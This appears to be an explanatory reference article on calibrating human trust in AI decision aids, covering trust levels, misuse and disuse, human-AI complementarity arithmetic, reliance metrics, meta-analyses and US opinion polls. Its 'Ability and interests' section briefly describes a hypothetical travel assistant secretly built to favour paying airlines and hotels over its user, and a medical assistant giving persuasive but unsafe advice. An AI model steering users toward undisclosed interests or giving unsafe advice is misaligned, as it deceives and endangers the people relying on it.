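# Calibrating trust in AI decision support: general trust, trust in a particular system, and selective reliance

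## Three levels of trust in AI

An AI decision aid gives a person a diagnosis, a forecast or some other recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Someone who accepts every recommendation will accept the mistaken ones too, and someone who accepts none gets no benefit from the aid. Researchers use "trust calibration" to mean both the match between a person's trust and what a system can do, and the work of improving that match. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 1980s, when engineers worried about operators who believed computer advice too readily or ignored their control systems, and to a model of trust in decision aids that Muir published in 1987.

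A radiologist reads chest X-rays with a diagnostic aid. She doubts AI in general and would say so in a survey, but she rates this aid highly because over the past year it has found several pneumonias she had missed. This morning she accepts its first two suggestions and rejects the third, a suspected tumour, because she knows the patient once had surgery at that spot and thinks the shadow is a scar.

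Her three judgements are consistent because they have different objects. General trust in AI is a person's attitude to AI as a class, held before or apart from experience with any one system. Trust in a particular system is a belief about how well one identifiable product or version performs a given kind of task, here finding disease on chest X-rays. A claim is a single output that she can accept or reject by itself, and selective reliance means accepting some claims and rejecting others, whether well or badly. Her reliance is appropriate if she accepts the correct claims and rejects the incorrect ones. Whether she judged the third suggestion correctly depends on what the shadow turns out to be.

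### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most influential definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, such as using the system or doing what it recommends. The paper explains how trust leads to reliance with a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow.

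Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and they list workload and self-confidence among the other influences on behaviour. A radiologist might skip a good aid because it takes a minute to load, while a colleague might follow an aid he distrusts because the hospital requires it. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour alone will misjudge both doctors, which is why "trust" and "reliance" should be kept as separate terms.

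Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor that party. They write about trust between people at work and distinguish it from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for cheating. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. The distinction between trust and predictability also applies to machines. If a decision aid misses every fracture in children, a doctor can predict its behaviour but has no reason to let it read a child's X-ray.

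Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system and the people behind it deserve trust for the task. Users cannot see it directly and have to infer it from cues. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which validates questionnaires on trust in AI, gives the example of someone who watches a chatbot write one excellent poem after another and concludes that it is highly competent. The paper calls trust "warranted" when it matches trustworthiness and "unwarranted" when it does not.

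Writers do not use these terms consistently. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and warn that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude under uncertainty has lasted, though, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still starts from it.

### What trust in one system rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as how often the radiologist's aid was right last year. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. She might learn that its developers trained it on images from scanners like hers, or that it analyzes only the current image, without the patient's history. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether she is using it for that. An aid designed to move urgent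 cases to the front of the queue is a poor tool for ruling out cancer, however accurately it sorts cases by urgency.

People infer one basis for trust from another. A long record of success suggests a sound method, and knowing the method lets a user guess how the system will do on a new kind of case. Lee and See write that trust with several bases tends to be stable, while trust with only one can collapse. For example, a doctor who knows only that the aid "has always been right" has little reason left to trust it after its first serious error.

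They then ask how good the trust is, which is a separate matter from how high it is. They use three measures.

Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. If a radiologist expects an AI aid to be right nine times in ten, and it is, her trust is well calibrated. She overtrusts the same aid if she thinks it almost never errs, and distrusts it if she thinks it is right only half the time.

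Resolution is how precisely her trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose the hospital tries three aids that are right in 60%, 80% and 95% of cases, and after a month with each she estimates their accuracy at 76%, 78% and 80%. Her ranking is correct, but her estimates span only 4 percentage points, while the aids' actual accuracy spans 35. She is about right on the middle aid and overestimates the weakest one.

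Trust can be specific in two ways. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust distinguishes between the things a system does. A doctor with high functional specificity trusts an AI aid on pneumonia but not on rib fractures, because she has noticed it is weak on bones. If her functional specificity is low, she has one opinion of the whole product. Temporal specificity is how far her trust follows changes in the aid's performance over time and across situations. If her department installs a new X-ray machine and her trust drops until somebody has checked the aid on the new images, she is responding to a change that a long-run average would hide.

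Good calibration at the level of the system does not secure good decisions about claims, and a little arithmetic makes this plain. Take 100 claims of which 80 are right, and a doctor who knows this figure exactly. She accepts 80 of the claims, but picks them without regard to their content. On average she will accept 64 right claims and 16 wrong ones, and reject 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. She has treated 68 of the 100 properly. Had she accepted everything, she would have treated 80 properly. Her belief about the system was perfect and did not help her, because it held no information about which 20 claims were wrong. That information has to come from somewhere else: the image, the patient's history, or some sign of doubt attached to the claim itself. (Whether accepting everything would have been a good policy depends also on how she does unaided, which is the question of complementarity,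 the case in which person and system together beat either alone.)

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of human use of automation supplied the older terms for getting this wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to slant their decisions towards the machine's output. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. According to Lee and See, overtrust leads to misuse and distrust leads to disuse. One of their examples of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

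According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often cause them by ignoring how rare the condition is. Suppose an aid flags 95% of patients who have a disease and 5% of those who do not, and one patient in a hundred has it. Among 10,000 patients, it raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. Both error rates are only 5%, yet about five in six alarms are false. A doctor who starts to dismiss the alarms is right that most are false, but she will also dismiss some of the true ones.

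Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can lead to both misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little), so designers and managers bear some of the blame when users rely on a decision aid badly.

Misuse and disuse describe how a person uses a whole system over time. For single claims, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong claim, and under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct one. A doctor can do both with the same aid in one morning, and a single figure for how much she relies on it would not show both errors.

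### Where differences in trust come from

Hoff and Bashir (2015) proposed another three-part scheme, which readers often confuse with the one used here. They reviewed 101 papers, published between 2002 and 2013, on experiments in which people worked with automated systems. They sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, regardless of the system. Situational trust varies with circumstances, such as task difficulty and risk. Learned trust comes from experience with the system.

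These layers are sources of variation in trust between people, or in one person from day to day. The levels in this reference instead distinguish what the trust or the decision is about, and the two schemes overlap only in part. No single theory supplies all three levels, which combine research on attitudes to technology, on trust in particular machines and on how people take advice.

| Level | What it is about | The radiologist | Nearest layer in Hoff and Bashir |
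| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General trust in AI | AI as a class | Doubts it | Dispositional, in part |
| Trust in a particular system | One product at one kind of task | Rates it highly | Learned, for the most part |
| Selective reliance | Single claims | Rejects the third | None: it is behaviour |

The first row includes the words "in part" because a person's attitude to AI does not depend only on temperament. The radiologist may doubt AI because she is wary by nature, because a different product once embarrassed her, or because of what she reads in the news. Situational trust has no row of its own. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) notes that task and setting can change trust independently of disposition. They can also change behaviour. On a night shift with forty images waiting, she may accept a suggestion that she would have questioned at noon.

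The importance of each layer also changes over time. Mayer and colleagues hold that a person's propensity to trust matters most before any information about the other party is available. *Diagnosing the locus of trust* (2016), a study of trust between people, mostly supports this. At first, judgements of another person's ability, integrity and benevolence depended mainly on who was judging. Over time, judgements of ability and integrity came to depend mainly on the person being judged, but judgements of benevolence still depended mainly on who was judging. A study of people can't establish that the same holds for AI, but if it does, a good track record would settle doubts about competence sooner than doubts about motives.

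Older evidence suggests that general trust is only loosely related to the other levels. Lee and See report that research on trust between people had found no reliable relation between global and specific trust. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures and those who scored low detected 18.7%, the opposite of what one would have guessed. A single experiment with 1990s automation is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that people with high general trust will rely on automation uncritically.

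### Ability and interests

A person can believe that an AI system is capable and still doubt that it serves her interests. Mayer and colleagues divide what makes someone seem trustworthy into ability, integrity (keeping to principles that one accepts) and benevolence (meaning one well). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do what it should, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. In its example, a user thinks that an assistant books holidays to suit his tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to him. The assistant is competent, but the user is wrong about whose interests it serves, and he could not have learned this from its accuracy figures.

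In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that an accurate view of a system can include both trust and distrust. Suppose a health insurer sets a woman's premium using a system that estimates her risk of future illness, and independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. She still has good reason to distrust it, even if its estimates do not run high, because the insurer would gain if they did. Similarly, if staff suspect that management bought a decision aid to cut jobs, a presentation on its error rate will not address their concern.

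People often place such trust in an organisation. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators are not interchangeable, so a survey answer about "trust in AI" may be about any of them. AI agents act as well as advise. *Assistant or Actor?* observes that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the result is correct.

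Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, offer some evidence that people keep these judgements apart. They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant embedded in a Reddit page and asked separately about its ability, integrity and benevolence. Participants who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three. When the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, participants who found the assistant more personlike rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably higher on ability or integrity. An overall trust score can hide this difference. The findings are correlations between answers that people gave at one sitting after a brief encounter, so they do not show that a humanlike manner causes people to see an assistant as benevolent.

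The line between ability and interests is not always clear. Gabriel and colleagues describe a medical assistant that developers have tuned on a forum where laypeople discuss illness, and which gives persuasive but unsafe advice. They count it as misaligned, but a hospital would probably call it incompetent.

### Whether one can trust a machine at all

Some philosophers hold that it is a category mistake to speak of trusting AI. As Gabriel and colleagues explain the objection, relying on something means predicting its behaviour from its past, whereas trusting someone means counting on their goodwill or commitment. Only a being with motives can have goodwill or betray someone. Paaßen and colleagues ask what it would mean to feel betrayed by your car. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust also fits this objection, since they apply it to parties whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition.

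Gabriel and colleagues reply that some users experience a relationship of trust with an AI system even when they know it is a machine, and that people can trust a system in a derived sense, through the people who built and tested it. Lee and See had similarly conceded twenty years earlier that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers.

Researchers can measure trust in AI without settling whether it is really trust. A questionnaire on trust in a diagnostic aid records what a doctor expects of the aid, though a philosopher may prefer to call this "expected reliability". This expectation is correlated with behaviour, though imperfectly. In a 2000 experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, described by Lee and See, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. In one condition they handed it to an automatic controller, and in the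 other to what they believed was another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in both. Participants' trust was more closely related to their decisions to delegate when they thought they were dealing with a machine than when they thought they were dealing with a person.

The objection is stronger against questions about loyalty or good intentions. A radiologist who gives her AI aid a low rating for benevolence may be judging the manufacturer or treating the software a little like a colleague, and nobody can tell which from the rating alone.

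## When relying on a system improves the decision

A person should accept a system's answer when the evidence suggests it is more likely to be right than the answer she would otherwise give. That evidence includes the system's record on similar cases, any sign that the answer is uncertain, and facts that she has and the system lacks. For example, a radiologist may know that a diagnostic aid is right in 80% of cases and that she is right in 70%. She can still be right to keep her own answer about a shadow on a scan if she remembers that the patient had an operation that left a scar there.

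This rule treats all errors as equally bad. If some do more harm than others, she has to weight the probability of each error by the harm it would do. Suppose that missing a tumour does nine times as much harm as a needless biopsy. She should then order the biopsy whenever the chance of a tumour exceeds 10%, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the aid reports a tumour and she thinks the chance of one is 15%, she should order the biopsy, although the report is probably wrong. If the aid reports no tumour, she should be more than 90% sure that there is none before she sends the patient home.

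### A thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes/no cases, where all errors are equally serious, a person and a system first answer separately. Both are right in 580 cases, only the system is right in 220, only the person is right in 120, and both are wrong in 80. The person alone scores 70% and the system alone 80%. Someone who always chose the right answer when the two differed would score 92%, missing only the 80 cases in which both are wrong.

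Where the two agree there is nothing to choose between, so the result depends on the 340 disagreements. The system is right in 220 of them, or 65%. Let *a* be the share of the system's right answers that the person accepts in these cases, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that she accepts. The number of cases she ends up getting right is

580 + 220*a* + 120(1 − *b*) = 700 + 220*a* − 120*b*.

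She needs 220*a* − 120*b* > 100 to beat the system's score of 800. Beating her own unaided score is much easier because it requires only 220*a* > 120*b*.

Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, both accept about 65% of the advice that contradicts them. Anna accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so *a* and *b* are both 0.65, and her final accuracy is 76.5%, which is worse than the system alone. Ben accepts 85% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, and his final accuracy is 85.3%. A manager who looked only at overall acceptance rates could not tell them apart.

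Anna would do better if she trusted the system more, but more trust alone can't take her above 800. If she accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate (*a* = *b*), the formula reduces to 700 + 100*a*, which reaches its maximum of 800 when she accepts everything. She does better than the system only if the share of wrong advice she rejects is more than 1.83 times (220/120) the share of right advice she rejects. Ben rejects 72% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice, a ratio of 4.8.

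### Complementarity depends on whose errors fall where

Ben and the system achieve complementarity because they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a pair's answer need not match either original answer. The 92% is therefore a ceiling only for a pair that chooses between two answers. When many diagnoses are possible, a doctor who compares her own with the aid's may arrive at a third.

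The individual accuracies of the person and the system do not alone determine how accurate their combined decisions can be. In every row of this table, the person is right in 700 cases and the system in 800.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only system right | Only person right | Both wrong | Perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person right only where the system is too | 700 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 80% |
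| The example above | 580 | 220 | 120 | 80 | 92% |
| Independent errors | 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 94% |
| Never wrong together | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the person has nothing to contribute, however well she chooses. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions that the correlation between human and model errors must meet for a pair to gain from working together. It finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err in different places from people had little effect.

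Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about how people combine advice with their own view. In their framework, complementarity depends on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors. They analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the algorithm erodes the human corrections the pair needs to beat the algorithm. They also found that a pair could outperform both members despite automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice against better evidence, as long as human and AI errors were sufficiently unrelated.

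People who have information of their own can still misuse a system's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to the person's information, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The paper concentrates on double counting. For example, a physician reads a laboratory result, the AI uses the same result, and she takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. In the model, people gain from AI advice despite this habit if the two sources of information overlap little. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, so its advice is better withheld until it improves. With high overlap, the best decisions always come from either the person alone or the AI alone. If the AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, the AI alone eventually does best at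 every level of overlap. This result is theoretical and depends on people not learning.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that stated confidence can't, in general, settle whose judgment should prevail. Their result concerns two parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the cases they give a 90% chance turn out positive. Any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident, will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule in effect always defers to the same party.

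Following whichever party is more confident can produce more errors than either makes alone. In a hypothetical case, a radiologist and an aid each read the same 600 scans. For the first 300, she puts the chance of disease at 90% every time, and 270 of the patients have it. The aid gives 100% for 250 of these patients, who all have the disease, and 40% for the other 50, of whom 20 have it. For the remaining 300 scans, they swap roles. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone makes 50 errors. Following the more confident party produces 60 errors, because on the 50 doubtful scans in each half, it means choosing the 90% estimate over the 40% one and declaring 30 healthy patients ill.

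The rule does not include information about which party tends to be right when the two disagree. In the first example, the 220 and the 120 provide that information. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require data of this kind or independent predictions. The one general exception they give is that it is always safe to follow a party who is certain and calibrated. They suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

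### Relying the wrong amount and choosing the wrong cases

Anna's score is low because she follows the system in the wrong cases, and someone else might get the same score by ignoring the system too often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for separating the two. The reliance level is the share of cases in which the person's final decision follows the system, counting only cases in which their answer before any advice differed from the system's.

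They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The rational baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better on average. In the example it is 80%.
- The rational benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and chooses between them as well as the evidence permits. If the evidence always revealed who was right, it would be 92%.
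- The third is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could get if forced to accept advice exactly as often as this person does.

Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the third score, which measures the damage from accepting advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the third score and the person's actual score, which measures the damage from accepting advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, but percentage points are easier to read here.

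| Person | Final accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores all advice | 70.0% | 22.0 | 0 |
| Anna | 76.5% | 0.1 | 15.4 |
| Accepts all advice | 80.0% | 12.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 85.3% | 0.1 | 6.6 |

Someone who ignores all advice needs to learn how good the system is, but Anna needs a different remedy. Telling her the system's accuracy could at best persuade her to accept all its advice, which would gain her 3.5 points. Helping her judge when to rely on it could gain her up to 15 points.

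Evidence seldom reveals the right answer every time, so the true benchmark is usually below perfect selection. If the case offers no clue, the benchmark falls to the baseline, and nobody can do better than always following the stronger party. This is why Guo and colleagues object to treating every accepted error as over-reliance. Anna's 78 accepted errors look like over-reliance, but she would have done better by accepting every answer, which suggests under-reliance. By their definition, a person over-relies if she accepts more answers overall than the ideal decision-maker would, and Anna's acceptance rate is almost the same as the ideal decision-maker's.

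Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with varying amounts of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from combining their answers with the AI's. The experiment could therefore hardly have found complementarity, whatever explanations the participants saw. Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. The pairs beat both the AI and the people working alone, but explanations didn't help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did accept too much advice, but that this reduced their performance very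 little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

The main estimates of the benchmark are upper bounds, because each question appears too few times to show what an ideal decision-maker could have inferred from it. The conclusions held under a more cautious estimate. The method also requires the answer a person gave before seeing the advice, which many workplaces never record. The named metrics of reliance that other researchers use have the same requirement.

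### When the system is rarely wrong

Suppose the system is right 97% of the time. A person reviews its answers and flags the ones she doubts, catching 80% of the errors but also flagging 10% of the right answers. In 1,000 answers, she flags 24 of the 30 errors and 97 of the 970 right answers. Only about one in five of her 121 flags points to a real error. This happens because errors are rare, the same reason Parasuraman and Riley gave for false alarms from machines.

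In a yes/no task, overriding every flagged answer would correct 24 errors but make 97 correct answers wrong, reducing accuracy from 97% to 89.7%. Checking each flagged answer by a method that establishes the correct answer would instead raise accuracy to 99.4%, but would require 121 checks. A flag should therefore prompt a check rather than an override.

The same reviewer could safely override a weaker system. If it were right 80% of the time, 160 of her 240 flags would be correct, and overriding them all would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%. She would break even with a system that is right eight times in nine, or about 89%. Above that, overriding every flag would lower accuracy, even if her judgement had not changed. With the 97% system, she would have to flag errors more than 32 times as readily as right answers (970/30) before overriding improved accuracy, and she flags them only eight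 times as readily. When the required ratio is that high, the advice to override only when certain is close to a practical rule.

The reviewer's overrides can lower accuracy and still reduce the total cost if missed errors cost much more than needless overrides. If a missed error costs 100 and a needless override costs 5, the 97% system alone makes 30 errors per 1,000 answers, at a cost of 3,000. With the reviewer, the six errors she misses cost 600 and the 97 correct answers she wrongly overrides cost 485. The total is 1,085, almost two thirds less than with the system alone.

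### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the chance of an error, times the chance that the check will catch it, times the loss the error would cause, exceeds the burden of checking. In the 97% system, a flagged answer has about a 20% chance of being wrong. If a check catches nine errors in ten, checking a flagged answer is worthwhile when the loss from an error would be at least 5.6 times the burden of the check. The 879 answers without a flag contain only six errors, so checking one of them is worthwhile only if the loss would be at least about 163 times the burden. That may be true of a missed cancer but is unlikely to be true of a wrong date in a meeting note.

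The rule needs two small corrections in practice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the effort of redoing the work when a check finds an error, which reduces the benefit of finding it. A check can also overturn a right answer, and the expected harm from that counts against checking. The same paper treats the depth of a check as a choice. A quick look finds the obvious errors, while later steps, such as recomputing a result or asking an expert, take more and more effort. One should therefore stop when the effort of the next step would outweigh its likely benefit. The model also calculates gains and losses separately for the worker and the institution, whose interests can easily diverge. If a worker spends her own time on checks while her employer bears the loss from errors, she has reason to check less than her employer would want.

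Often a person can also reject an answer outright. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies the choice between accepting an answer, rejecting it and checking it thoroughly, given an easy but fallible indication of whether it is right. Its method assigns separate losses to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a thorough check always gives the truth and has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 20, and rejecting a right one has a loss of 5. One should then accept an answer that is more than 95% likely to be right, reject one that is less than 20% likely to be right, and check anything in between. The 97% system's flagged answers are right about 80% of the time, so they should be checked, while its unflagged answers are safe to accept.

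A check that cannot change the decision has no value, however informative it is. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) examined how seven language models chose whether to test an unreliable partner before relying on it. In one scenario, testing added a loss of 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models chose to test. Not testing was the best choice in 32 of the 74 scenarios. The results don't show how people behave, but a hospital makes the same mistake when it requires staff to confirm every output of an aid, including those that would not change the treatment.

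People seem more inclined to check too little than too much. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite an earlier review that found undue trust more likely when outputs are harder to verify and when the system is more accurate. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn from checking, assumes that people who can choose whether to check do so less when an assistant seems more reliable. Checking a more reliable system less is sensible to a point, because each check is less likely to find an error, but it becomes harmful when attention falls faster than the error rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

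### How often pairs beat the better partner

The largest body of evidence on complementarity from before 2025 is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

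On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Anna's result has the same pattern. Effects differed greatly between experiments, and two features of the experiments accounted for some of the differences.

The more important factor was whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One experiment in the sample used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a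 task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. People who favour their own first answer lose little accuracy when they are better than the AI at the task, but a lot when they are worse.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs showed a loss in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They showed a gain in creation tasks, such as writing a text (g = 0.19), but this estimate comes from 34 comparisons and is not reliably different from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to say much about that arrangement.

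Later work has questioned how far the negative average generalizes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people about 30 trials in one session, without practice and without telling them which answers had been correct, so participants had little chance to become like Ben. In the ten studies that did include such feedback, human–AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), while pairs in studies without feedback did worse (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger among studies in which the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31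 without). No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

Stronger models have not removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the pairs again did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the larger figure does not establish that the shortfall has grown. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this was one of many exploratory comparisons. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples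 by hand, which is a reason for caution about the details. The broad result agrees with individual trials with professionals. In a 2024 trial cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%.

Where law or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, the relevant test is whether people decide better with the aid than without it, not whether the combination beats the better of the two alone. Both meta-analyses found that people did improve with the aid. Vaccaro and colleagues add that it may be worth keeping people involved even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that they prevent rare errors with very serious consequences. Many of the experiments they reviewed weighted all errors equally, so a person who lowered overall accuracy but prevented the worst errors would have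 counted as a failure.

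## Measuring general trust and trust in one system

A radiologist who ignores a good AI diagnostic aid may not know how good it is, may dislike AI in general, or may work for a hospital that discourages using the aid. These causes need different remedies, and the quickest way to distinguish them is to ask her. The question has to specify whether it is about AI in general or her particular aid. If a manager asks "Do you trust AI?", a radiologist who doubts AI in general but rates her own aid highly will answer no, and the manager may cancel a product she wants to keep.

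### Opinion polls

Pollsters usually measure general trust with a question or two. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults how much of the time they thought they could trust the information generated by AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 3% answered almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The share who had used AI tools to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, but the share who chose one of the top two trust answers hardly changed, from 22% (Quinnipiac University, 2025) to 21%.

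Three other recent American polls give quite different impressions. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) how much people trust the information AI provides. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), produced with the Associated Press, asked how confident people are that such information is reliable and factual. YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI itself.

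| Poll | Fieldwork | More trusting answers | Less trusting answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NORC | November 2025 | A lot 5%, some 45% | Not much 31%, none 19% |
| YouGov | February 2026 | A fair amount or more 35% | Not much or none 58% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | Almost all of the time 3%, most 18% | Only some 49%, hardly ever 27% |
| AP-NORC | July–August 2026 | Extremely or very confident 9% | Not very or not at all 49% |

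This table could support a claim that 50%, 21% or 9% of Americans trust information from AI. Much of the difference comes from how the polls treat lukewarm answers. NORC counts "some trust" as trust; without those answers, its figure would be 5%. Quinnipiac's nearest equivalent, "only some of the time", sounds like a criticism. NORC and AP-NORC report similar levels of distrust, at 50% and 49%. Because wording affects the results this much, comparing answers to the same question over time is a better way to tell whether trust is rising. Even these comparisons differ a little. AP-NORC (2026) found that confidence in AI-generated information had improved somewhat since 2024, while Quinnipiac found no real change in a year.

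Respondents also think of different things when asked about AI. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults what type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, 7% named images and videos, and 4% gave a negative opinion instead. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents. So hardly anyone is likely to think of software that reads X-rays when a pollster asks about AI. A definition helps, and Quinnipiac gave one earlier in the interview, defining AI as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, "such as creating text, images, and making decisions". This still covers chatbots, deepfakes and diagnostic aids.

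Measuring trust in the companies behind AI requires a separate question. In the Pew survey, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

### Using AI without trusting it

In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults had used AI for research, and 21% said they could trust its information most of the time. Even if everyone in that 21% had used it for research, another 30% of adults had done so without saying they could trust it that often. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". It may be smaller than it looks, because someone who once asked a chatbot about the history of tea counts as having used AI for research and has little to lose if the answer is wrong.

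People may also be selective about topics. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 20% had used AI for medical advice. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information in October 2026, when about half used chatbots for some purpose. Not using them for election information would be sensible for people who think AI is often wrong about politics, but it could also reflect a lack of interest in the election.

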